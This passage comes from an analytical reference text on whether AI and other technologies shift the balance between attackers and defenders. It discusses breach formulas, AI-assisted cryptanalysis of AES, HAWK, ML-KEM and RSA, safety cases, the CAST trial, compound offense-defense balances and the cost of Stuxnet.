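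Defenders may behave in the same way. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than the ships it saves. The more valuable the target, the more its owner can afford to spend on defense, and this spending partly offsets a shift toward offense.

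This is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which attackers improve and defenders don't. But as with crime online, a steady level of losses would not show that the balance between offense and defense had held. Suppose the cheapest way to stop the drones costs $9 billion. If the navy pays, the carrier survives, but a $10,000 threat has forced a $9 billion expense. That is an enormous advantage for offense, and the navy may decide that carriers are no longer worth building.

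Critics reply that the argument is circular. Whether a new weapon shifts the balance depends on how much the countermeasures cost, and the comparison with oil rests on the assumption that they will be cheap. Supporters concede that some weapons will raise defenders' costs but maintain that people usually overestimate the increase. They may be right about most weapons, but past overestimates don't help identify the exceptions.

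Countermeasures also have to arrive in time. Rising prices gave oil buyers years of warning. The Secret Service had President Kennedy's open car rebuilt with armor and a fixed roof only after a rifleman killed him in it in 1963. The United States could absorb that loss and learn from it, but an engineered pandemic might come with no earlier warning.

In ecology, too, feedback preserves both predator and prey only if it acts faster than the damage. Foxes that eat too many rabbits go hungry and have fewer young, which lets the rabbits recover, and the two populations can rise and fall together for a very long time. In a small enclosure, however, the foxes may catch the last rabbit before hunger reduces their own numbers.

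The comparison with oil fails in two other ways. Attackers look for ways around a countermeasure, whereas nobody tries to make vegetable oil useless once manufacturers switch to it. A manufacturer who finds a cheaper material keeps the savings, but a country that pays for pandemic protection shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it has a reason to spend less than the protection is worth.

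### Slogans and lists

People arguing about cybersecurity often use slogans in place of models. Pessimists say that attackers need only one success. Optimists say that attackers must get through every layer of defense. Both are correct, and a single formula contains both. Suppose a system has *n* separate paths to its data, each with *k* layers of defense, and an attacker gets past any one layer with probability *b*. In its simplest form, the formula in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives the chance of a breach as

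1 − (1 − *b*ᵏ)ⁿ

Optimists point out that an attacker with a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers succeeds on a given path 0.1% of the time. Pessimists respond that with 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 9.5%. A fourth layer on every path would cut this to 1%, while growth to 1,000 three-layer paths would raise it to 63%. If AI doubled the attacker's chance at each layer to 20%, the chance with three layers and 100 paths would be 55%.

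The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, concludes that attackers have the advantage today, partly because three of the four levels in its full analysis favor them. But the fourth level, the number of layers, favors defenders, and a single extra layer can outweigh many extra paths. The association concedes that nobody can measure the variables in its formula, and without measurements the formula doesn't favor either side. The formula also treats the paths as independent, although one stolen password can open several of them and one extra login check can close several.

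Longer lists have the same problem. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed the literature and collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running. But defenders design the networks that attackers have to cross, can monitor everything on them, and share what they learn with one another. Lohn deliberately does not weigh the arguments against each other, and he concludes that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer" to whether AI will favor offense or defense.

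Having nine arguments on each side doesn't show that attack and defense are balanced, because some effects are larger than others. Suppose two changes each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, and a third halves it. Two of the three changes favor attackers, yet their chance of success falls by about 40%. Some of the arguments also overlap, so a list may be longer only because someone has divided one point into several.

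Whether an argument favors offense or defense can depend on the numbers. Lohn observes that AI might help defenders catch intruders more quickly but still leave them worse off if it also multiplies the attempts. An attacker who makes 100 attempts with a 2% chance of success gets in twice on average. If better defenses cut the chance to 0.5% but AI lets the attacker make 1,000 attempts, the attacker gets in five times on average.

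Researchers can estimate some of these magnitudes by having AI agents compete in attack and defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes capture-the-flag games in which agents attacked other teams' systems while keeping their own online. It compares the results with the usual reasons for expecting attackers to win, such as slow patching in hospitals. There was no statistically significant difference between attack and defense when a defense counted as successful only if the system stayed available. This is some evidence against an inevitable offense advantage, but failing to detect a difference does not show that the sides were equal. The games also placed both sides under the same constraints, whereas a hospital with old equipment faces different constraints from the gang attacking it.

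### Whether the conditions hold

General models can refute claims of impossibility, such as the claim that defenders must eventually lose because attackers need only one success. The flaw model shows that defenders need not lose if the flaws are limited in number, defenders can find almost all of them, and they can fix what they find faster than programmers add more. But whether those conditions hold depends on the particular software, and algebra cannot show that they do.

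Garfinkel and Dafoe also count a flaw as harmless once the defender has discovered it, which leaves out the work of developing and installing a fix. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, write that AI will "probably" favor defense eventually, especially in systems that are easy to patch and verify, such as phones and web browsers. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, also expects defenders to gain in the long run, but expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because fixes reach users slowly.

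The models give even less support in cases that no one has worked through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Anyone who applies their result to biology has to say what the weak points are, whether defenders could ever cover them all, and what covering one would involve.

Even for software, the model cannot be used to tell which stage the contest has reached. A rise in zero-days could mean that both sides find 10% of flaws and are improving, in which case the worst is still to come. A fall could mean that the peak has passed, or that attackers have lost interest. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

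One way to estimate how many flaws a program has is to have two teams search it separately. If each finds 100 flaws and 90 of them are the same, each team has probably found about 90% of the total, which would be around 111. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both use similar AI models, their findings will overlap more for that reason alone, and the estimate will be too low.

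## The demand for a specific mechanism

A general model can identify conditions under which defense will win, but checking whether they hold requires the details of a particular attack and defense. Some skeptics therefore want those details before they believe that defense will win. When an optimist says that AI will make the vaccine, they ask which pathogen it is for, how long testing and manufacturing will take, and how many people will have had a dose when the outbreak reaches them. One of Tabarrok's readers called for this kind of detailed analysis, and he expected it to show defenders ahead in computer security and attackers ahead in biology.

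These skeptics want an explanation of the specific mechanism by which defense would outpace offense. Mozilla's search for flaws in Firefox was a start, but it left several questions open.

### Six parts of a mechanism-level case

Security engineers regularly have to make such cases for systems that must withstand deliberate attack, and safety engineers for systems that must withstand accidents. The six parts below are this reference's synthesis of what they do, and neither profession uses exactly this list.

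| Part | In the Firefox example | Practice it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| A named attacker and harm | A criminal who wants to take over computers through a flaw in the browser | Threat models in security engineering |
| The steps by which the defense stops the attack | Mozilla finds the flaw, repairs it and sends out the repair before the criminal finds it | Safety cases |
| Tests against an adversary who adapts | Skilled attackers with the same AI models search the repaired browser | Red teams and public code-breaking in security engineering |
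| The cost ratio at the margin | What Mozilla pays to remove one more flaw, against what the criminal pays to find another | Security economics |
| Deployment to those exposed, in time | How many users have the repaired version, and how soon | Patch management and vaccination programs |
| What happens if it fails | Whether an intruder who gets into one browser tab can reach the rest of the computer | Failure analysis in safety engineering |

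The cost ratio at the margin is the cost of one more unit of defense divided by the cost of the extra attack that cancels it. If a better lock costs a shopkeeper $100 and a burglar can defeat it with a $10 tool, the ratio is ten, which favors the burglar. In the 1980s, the US government adopted a similar comparison as one of its official criteria for missile defense.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. British regulators came to rely on safety cases for oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator divides the claim that the platform is safe into smaller claims, until each one depends on a test, a calculation or an inspection. A critic can then point to the one that fails. The claim that AI will help defenders more than attackers is too general to check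 in this way.

Having a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone has analyzed the risks carefully. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. They wrote the safety case as an argument about specific mechanisms, but their belief that the aircraft was safe came from its past record.

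Most safety cases also deal with hazards, such as leaking fuel, that do not respond to the defense. A burglar does respond, by looking for an unlocked window, so the list's requirement for adaptive testing comes from security engineering.

### Encryption, a case that largely passes

Suppose an eavesdropper records the traffic between a patient's laptop and a hospital, and wants to read it. Cryptographers assume that he knows everything about the cipher except the key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. The laptop and the hospital encrypt their data with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted in 2001. Both computers hold the same secret key, often a string of 128 random bits. Without it, the eavesdropper can do little better than try keys until one works.

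A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. An attacker who makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second would need these times to try every key:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 14 days |
| 128 bits | about 10¹³ years |
| 256 bits | about 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

This protection costs the user almost nothing. AES scrambles the data in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so doubling the key length adds about 40% to a computing job that most people never notice. If an attacker can afford a million-dollar search, adding one bit to the key means he needs another million dollars, while the user spends a tiny fraction of a cent more. The ratio of the user's added cost to the attacker's is therefore very close to zero.

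Cryptographers test ciphers by publishing the designs and letting anyone try to break them. AI has made these tests harder to pass. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that Mythos Preview devised on a version of AES weakened from ten rounds to seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its type, though it still requires the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ inputs of the attacker's choosing. The same speedup against full AES would be like shortening the key by eight to ten bits, and the 10¹³ years needed to break it would fall to a little over 10¹⁰. With a margin this wide, defenders can absorb a lot of ordinary progress by attackers and would be in trouble only if someone found a radically better method.

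Some candidates fail these tests, which is a reason to take a pass seriously. HAWK was a proposed scheme for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message or a piece of software. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace it.

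Deployment is harder to judge because cryptographers are still replacing part of the system. AES needs both sides to share a key, and strangers on the internet have traditionally agreed on one using methods that a large quantum computer could break. NIST has chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, including ML-KEM, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, or grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, which carries data for many websites.

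Other systems will take longer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government has given its agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. It also quotes a National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Someone could intercept a medical record in 2026 and read it in 2036, so the new encryption is in time only if it is in place before the record is sent.

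Engineers have also planned for failure. Browsers usually pair ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5% chance of failing over twenty years and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The two methods use different kinds of mathematics, which makes independence more plausible, though a bug in the program that runs them could still expose both. Adding a backup later would not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

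### The limits of encryption

Nobody has proved that AES or ML-KEM is hard to break. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, a conjecture in computer science that nobody has managed to prove. The one-time pad is provably secure, but it needs a fresh secret key as long as the message. People trust AES because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so the mechanism-level case for encryption relies partly on a trend argument.

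This trend argument is better than most because cryptographers know who tried, what methods they used and how far they got. But that record shows what human experts could do. HAWK's two quiet years with them did not predict what happened when an AI model spent 60 hours on it.

This worry became more than theoretical on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published a new method for attacking ML-KEM and a related standard with a quantum computer. Martin reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers that saw the results in advance, calculated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. The panel expected other researchers to make the attack more efficient but could not say whether it would ever become practical. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

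In a separate disclosure on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had each found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography now in use. They called the weaknesses no immediate threat and did not say which systems were affected. They also noted that the weaknesses "have always existed." Users of those systems had therefore been relying on a partly false belief, and their experience would not have revealed this.

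Weak keys also stay in use long after stronger ones are available. RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Factoring is much quicker than trying every key, so RSA keys have to be long. By NIST's usual estimates, a 1,024-bit RSA key protects about as well as an 80-bit key for a cipher like AES, and a 3,072-bit key about as well as a 128-bit one. Moving from the shorter RSA key to the longer one multiplies the attacker's work by about 280 trillion and the user's by roughly 27, but the defender gets this advantage only after changing the key.

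In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA with less computation. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes one attack in which someone gets a signing device to sign about four billion inputs of his choosing, and can then forge a signature on something else without learning the secret key. Another team had done this in September using 1,380 core-years, the work of one processor core for 1,380 years. DeepMind's agents needed 391 core-years, which took 3.2 days on many processors. However, they attacked a software imitation of a signing device. Factoring the same key would have taken 500,000 to a million core-years.

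DeepMind's other method would cut the work of factoring each additional key by a factor of about 30, after preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key. On those figures, an attacker could break 100 keys with a little more work than four used to take. These figures are only calculated, since nobody has implemented the method yet. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. NIST's rules have long forbidden new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, but they still allow computers to accept old signatures made with them.

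The forgery attack also shows how attackers avoid solving the hard problem. Schneier pointed out in *New Attack Against RSA* that the September version worked only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting RSA normally adds. The DeepMind team then found that padding in one common format stops helping if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the block being signed. They have not yet forged a full signature that way, and the method fails if the device computes the message's digital fingerprint itself.

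Other failures have nothing to do with the strength of the cipher. The first flaws that Mythos Preview found in widely used encryption software were programming mistakes. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find faults in eight published cryptographic designs. Every fault lay in how the designers had built on a hard problem, and none made the problem itself easier to solve. In 2016 the FBI took Apple to court for help in guessing the passcode to a mass shooter's encrypted iPhone, then dropped the case after paying an outsider for another way in.

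Encryption therefore meets the demand for a specific mechanism when the attacker is an eavesdropper, but much less clearly when the attacker is a criminal group that wants the hospital's patient records. The group can trick a nurse into revealing her password, and the hospital's computer will then decrypt the records.

### A good mechanism with a bad outcome

An optimist could supply all six parts and still be wrong, because plausible mechanisms are easy to invent. People who study medical evidence have a standard example of a plausible mechanism that was badly misleading.

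In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who often had extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat can set off a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives, and doctors prescribed them. There was some evidence for each step in this reasoning.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested the conclusion. Doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1,498 patients. After an average of ten months, patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to have died from a disturbed heart rhythm and 2.5 times as likely to have died from any cause. The organizers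 stopped that part of the trial early and continued with a third drug, but stopped again in 1992 because it was also causing harm. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended but also made dangerous rhythms more lethal.

The doctors had measured a step on the way to the outcome they cared about, and people who argue about defense often do the same. They may count the software flaws that a company repairs, as the doctors counted extra heartbeats, instead of the hospitals that lose their records, which correspond to the deaths. Repairs and break-ins could both rise, for example if each published repair showed attackers where to look.

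People usually take CAST to show that statistics should outrank mechanisms, as the philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick does. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that another philosopher, Bennett Holman, disagrees. He treats the episode as a case of massive bias from drug companies' money, and concludes that it doesn't show that statistical evidence is better. If he is right, doctors should have worried less about the type of evidence and more about who was paying for it. Companies that sell defensive AI have a similar interest in stories about why it will work.

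*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for later extending the trial's results from recent heart attack patients to people with quite different heart problems, without data to support this. To judge whether the results apply to a new group, a doctor needs some idea of the mechanism by which the drugs killed people in the first group.

### The inside view and the outside view

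The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a more general reason to distrust detailed stories. A forecaster can take the inside view, working through the particulars of the case at hand, or the outside view, asking how similar cases turned out. Kahneman's favorite example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. Its members expected to finish in about two years, but it took them eight. After they made that estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague how similar teams had fared and learned that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

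Detail can make a forecast more convincing and less likely to be true. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Their typical answer was 0.14%. Another group, asked for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations, typically answered 0.47%, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

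A detailed account of how a defense would work can be more convincing than it should be. If the defense depends on six independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all six work is about 53%. A reader who finds each step convincing may still come away nearly certain that the defense will work.

But the outside view requires a class of similar cases, and people can disagree about which class is right. Someone judging HAWK in 2025 could have compared it with ciphers that have lasted for decades, or with new proposals for post-quantum standards, several of which had already failed. Researchers broke one of them, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. The second comparison is better because HAWK was also new and relied on a problem that few people had attacked. That reason comes from the details of the case, so choosing the class partly depends on the inside view. For AI systems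 that defend against other AI systems, there is hardly any record to choose from.

### Mechanisms and outcomes together

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medical researchers normally need both kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. They need to show that the outcome changes with the supposed cause and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. If people who take a drug live longer, they may have been healthier to begin with, and a known mechanism makes that explanation less likely. If a drug has a helpful mechanism, a harmful one may outweigh it, as happened in CAST, and researchers need data on deaths to learn the net effect.

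Critics say this asks for too much. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths from childbed fever fell from 18% of patients in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because they knew of no mechanism for it, and women went on dying elsewhere. Critics such as Howick think good evidence about outcomes should have been enough.

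Defenders of the thesis answer that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of how it works. This answers the Semmelweis example, but it also weakens the thesis. A well-run randomized trial leaves few other explanations for its result, so it is already evidence that some mechanism exists, and requiring evidence of a mechanism as well adds very little.

The critics have the better argument where good trials are possible, but such trials are rarely possible for large-scale attacks. Nobody can assign countries at random to face an engineered pandemic with or without a new vaccine. Attackers, unlike the germs Semmelweis dealt with, also study defenses and look for ways around them, so a good record against last year's attacks may not carry over to next year's. An optimist about defense therefore needs both a specific mechanism and a good record more than a doctor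 does.

For encryption, we have both a mechanism and evidence about outcomes. The mechanism is that an attacker must search through the keys, and the evidence is that attackers who could profit from breaking a cipher generally look for another way in. When a harm has never happened, there is no data on the final outcome, but researchers can still measure intermediate outcomes, such as how many people catch ordinary flu in buildings with cleaner air. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes.

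### Stories of attack

Pessimists should meet the same demand, since an account of how an attack would happen is also a mechanism. One of Tabarrok's readers supposed, for the sake of argument, that laboratory experiments had produced Covid-19. He estimated that five years of such work would cost $34 million and compared this with $29.4 trillion in damage, a ratio of nearly a million to one. This comparison assumes the hardest step, that a group with $34 million and five years would succeed in making a pandemic germ. It also leaves out what prevention would have cost.

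The cryptographic alarms of 2026 ranged from attacks that anyone could check to unsupported rumors. Anthropic's researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. They couldn't run the attack on seven-round AES, and two of them needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The quantum attack on ML-KEM requires a machine that doesn't exist. In November, people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA, without describing how the attack worked.

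Unlike optimists, pessimists have the excuse that publishing the steps of a real attack may help someone carry it out. For example, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December merely weaken the affected systems or break them completely. Outsiders can't check a claim like that, but a few trusted experts can, as the review group did with the attack on ML-KEM before publication. Outsiders can also watch how people who know the details act. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change that suggests they take the weaknesses seriously.

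Asking for steps can also make danger look smaller than it is. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 60% chance of working, the whole attack has about an 8% chance. But attackers may have many routes, and with ten independent routes of that kind, the chance that at least one works is about 55%. A pessimist who can't make a convincing case for any single route may still be right that one of them will work, though he has to show that the routes exist and don't all depend on the same difficult step. An optimist who shows how a defense stops one attack has dealt with only one route.

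## The view that there is no single balance to forecast

Some scholars of war and computer security think there is no general answer to whether defense will outpace offense, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom, what the attacker wants and how skilled each side is. They think it is usually a mistake to generalize from a defense that stops one attack to all of "cyber" or "biology." Some of them add that a better defense in one conflict can leave everyone less safe.

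### Two countries with two balances

Suppose a country on open plains has a rival in the mountains. To seize half of its rival's territory, the plains country would have to spend three dollars for every dollar the rival spends on defense. This 3:1 ratio of attack to defense spending gives defense the advantage.

The mountain country could also attack. Its rival's land is exposed, and the mountain country has spent years building forces for attack, so the rival would have to spend six dollars to counter each dollar spent on an invasion, a ratio of 1:6 that favors offense. The same two rivals therefore have two balances, depending on which of them attacks.

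Critics of defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up protective technologies in preference to dangerous ones, combine the two ratios into a compound balance, an idea that goes back to Glaser and Kaufmann. They multiply 3/1 by 1/6 and get 1/2, or 1:2. The product compares what attack and defense cost the same country:

| | Plains country | Mountain country |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attacking, per dollar the other side spends on defense | $3.00 | $0.17 |
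| Cost of defending, per dollar the other side spends on attack | $6.00 | $0.33 |

For both countries, attacking costs half as much as defending. The plains country is bad at both, especially defending, while the mountain country is good at both but better at attacking. Both therefore have a compound balance below one, which pushes them toward attack, even though the plains country would have to outspend its victim three to one.

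This reasoning assumes that a country can protect itself by attacking. It can if a first strike would disarm the rival. But a country that seizes half its neighbor's land and then faces the rest of the neighbor's army may be no safer than before.

### A wall that helps a third country attack

Now suppose the plains country fortifies all its borders. The mountain country must then spend as much on attacking as its rival spends on defending, so that ratio moves from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance rises from 1:2 to 3:1, and both countries do better by defending.

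But the plains country also borders a coastal country that has secretly stockpiled highly contagious germs. The coastal country has never used them, because an outbreak would spread back across the border and it is too poor to protect its own people. The new walls keep infected people from crossing, so releasing the germs becomes much safer for the coastal country. Suppose the compound balance between these two countries is now 1:50. The geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1/4, so by this measure the three-country system favors attack, even though the walls worked as planned.

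Whether the walls made the system worse depends on the earlier balance with the coastal country. The walls improved the balance with the mountain country sixfold, so the average falls only if the coastal balance worsened by more than sixfold, which requires it to have started better than about 1:8. The answer also depends on how the balances are averaged, and there is no agreed method. A geometric mean gives equal weight to a border war and an engineered plague, but someone who weighted conflicts by the deaths they could cause would object to the walls after a much smaller shift in the coastal balance.

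The example is contrived, but a country that secretly vaccinated its own people against a germ could similarly release that germ with less fear. Missile defense is the best-known real case of a defense that may make rivals less safe.

*Offense-defense theory*, a statistical study, tested whether shifts in a single worldwide balance changed the number of wars and armed disputes between states. Its results cast doubt on the theory. The balance may matter less than theorists thought, or a worldwide average may hide differences between pairs of rivals.

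### The same weapons with opposite results

The balance can also change when the weapons stay the same. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001), Stephen Biddle argued that the balance depends mainly on strategy and tactics, whereas most earlier theorists had emphasized technology.

In September 2022, Ukraine recaptured more than 6,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in less than two weeks. The front had barely moved for months before that summer ended, and many commentators had concluded that cheap precision weapons had begun an age of defense advantage. Ukraine's attack near Kherson, with the same kinds of weapons, made only limited progress for over a month and led to many casualties. Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, attributes the difference to how Russia had deployed its troops. It had put its better units in deep, prepared positions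 at Kherson and left weaker units in thinner defenses at Kharkiv.

Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive failed, and Stephen Biddle again thought the best explanation was that Russia had defended in depth, according to the Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*. An explanation that always appeals to skill could become circular if analysts judged skill by who won. Biddle partly avoids this by pointing to things an observer can check before a battle, such as the depth of the defenses and whether there are reserves behind them. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* describes how he also tested his theory on three battles that seemed to suit rival explanations, including a failed British attempt to break out of Normandy in 1944, and then with statistics and computer simulations.

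Biddle's work still supports some general statements. He finds that when both armies are skilled and motivated, the usual result for more than a century has been a slow advance with heavy losses, despite enormous changes in weapons. A forecaster can use that finding only after establishing that both armies are skilled and motivated.

### Sorting weapons into offensive and defensive

If so much depends on use, it is hard to say which technologies are defensive. At the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932, governments tried to agree on which weapons were offensive so that they could restrict them, but they never agreed on a list. Britain, which had a large surface fleet to protect, wanted to abolish submarines, while countries with small navies considered them defensive.

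Software is no easier to classify as offensive or defensive. A program that searches a hospital's network for weaknesses is equally useful to the hospital's testers and to a thief. The Cato Institute, a think tank, considers offense and defense nearly impossible to tell apart in cyberspace. Its example is "defend forward," a US strategy that aims to protect American networks but involves moves that can look like attacks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to speed up only protective technologies.

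Glaser and Kaufmann replied in 1998 that measuring the balance doesn't require sorting weapons into offensive and defensive. An analyst can assume that both sides use everything they have and then estimate what the attacker would need to spend to win a particular war. The analyst counts tanks to the extent that they help the attacker advance or the defender counterattack. Military planners routinely make this kind of comparison, which they call a net assessment.

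The reply shows that the balance can be measured in principle, but net assessments can be badly wrong. Before the Gulf War of 1991, prominent analysts forecast American losses using computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgment. The closest forecast was more than twice the true figure, the next closest was off by a factor of six, and most were off by a factor of more than ten, even though the analysts knew who would attack, for what goal and with what weapons. Estimates this rough can still show which side has the advantage when it is very large, but they can't distinguish a two-to-one advantage for one side from the same advantage for the other.

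### What Stuxnet cost

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) tried to measure the balance for a single cyber operation, Stuxnet. Stuxnet was a computer worm designed by the United States and Israel that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010. Slayton estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions. By that estimate, defense had an advantage of very roughly ten to one in this case, although many policymakers assumed that cyberspace favors offense.

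Slayton's policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), explains why the attack was so expensive. Breaking into a computer can be cheap, but covertly damaging a centrifuge also requires knowing how its operators control the pressure inside it. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down, so an attacker needs human spies. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, likewise thinks costs favor the defender when the goal is to degrade an information system, and that people mistakenly equate disruption and espionage with degradation.

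A defense can be much cheaper than the attack and still fail to deter it, as happened with Stuxnet. Slayton argues that any measure of the balance should include what each side stands to gain, and she estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. Stuxnet set the program back by less than three months. At that rate, three months would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers probably spent.

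In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton calls her figures "retrospective order-of-magnitude estimates" and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. Another cost model reaches the opposite conclusion about who had the advantage in Stuxnet, with the defender spending seven dollars for each dollar the attacker spent. The two results differ by a factor of roughly 70. For the 2007 cyberattacks that knocked Estonian websites offline, the same model has defenders spending $424 per attacker dollar. Both analyses still suggest that sabotaging machinery is much harder for attackers, relative to defenders, than simpler operations are.

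Slayton doubts that exercises can supply better numbers. She asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said the staff didn't collect this information because recording attempts would distract the people making them. He also said the exercises were too artificial to be a good source of data. In contests between AI agents, a computer can record every attempt without distracting the agents, but these contests can be just as artificial.

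### Lone attackers and natural threats

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted an approach called defensive acceleration. Its supporters can reply that many of these complications come from rivalry between states. When a natural strain of flu spreads, everyone is a defender, so a stockpile of masks doesn't provoke a first strike and there is no second ratio to multiply by.

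A lone terrorist with a pathogen is almost as simple a case. It is clear who the attacker is, and he has no territory that anyone wants to seize. Cleaner air in public buildings would make attacks by him and many others like him less likely to succeed, whatever their motives. A judgment about a whole domain, such as "biology now favors attackers less than it did," could then be a fair summary of many separate contests. For this reason, even the critics who use the compound balance accept that some defensive acceleration is promising.

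A broad judgment can also be useful without an exact ratio. Lohn notes that scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors offense but have not reached a consensus. He sets that dispute aside and asks only which way AI will move the balance from where it is now. A government deciding whether to pay for defensive tools can use the answer even if it never learns which side has the advantage today.

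But a summary of many contests can hide the few that matter most. Suppose there are 100 potential attackers, each with a 1% chance of success. Ninety-nine are amateurs who would each kill 1,000 people if they succeeded, and the other is a state laboratory that would kill ten million. A new defense halves the amateurs' chances but doesn't affect the laboratory's. Defenders are now better off in 99 of the 100 contests, but expected deaths have fallen by only about 0.5%. The defense may still be worth buying.

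### Stating the scope of a claim

A claim that defense will win therefore needs to specify the attackers, targets, goals and period it covers. One testable claim is that by 2028, a criminal gang without inside help will have to spend more to steal a mid-sized hospital's records than the hospital spends to protect them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly narrows its scope to "trailing-edge" organizations, those that lag behind in security. It argues that attacks have depended on a small supply of skilled people, and that AI could make attacks far more numerous by doing their work.

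Anyone who uses evidence from one contest to support a claim about another has to show that the causes of the first result are also present in the second. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano criticized Slayton for choosing Stuxnet, which he considered a likely outlier. She answered that people study Chernobyl because it was important, without assuming it was typical. Stuxnet's importance is a good reason to study it, but doesn't justify using its costs to predict what an attack on a power grid would cost.

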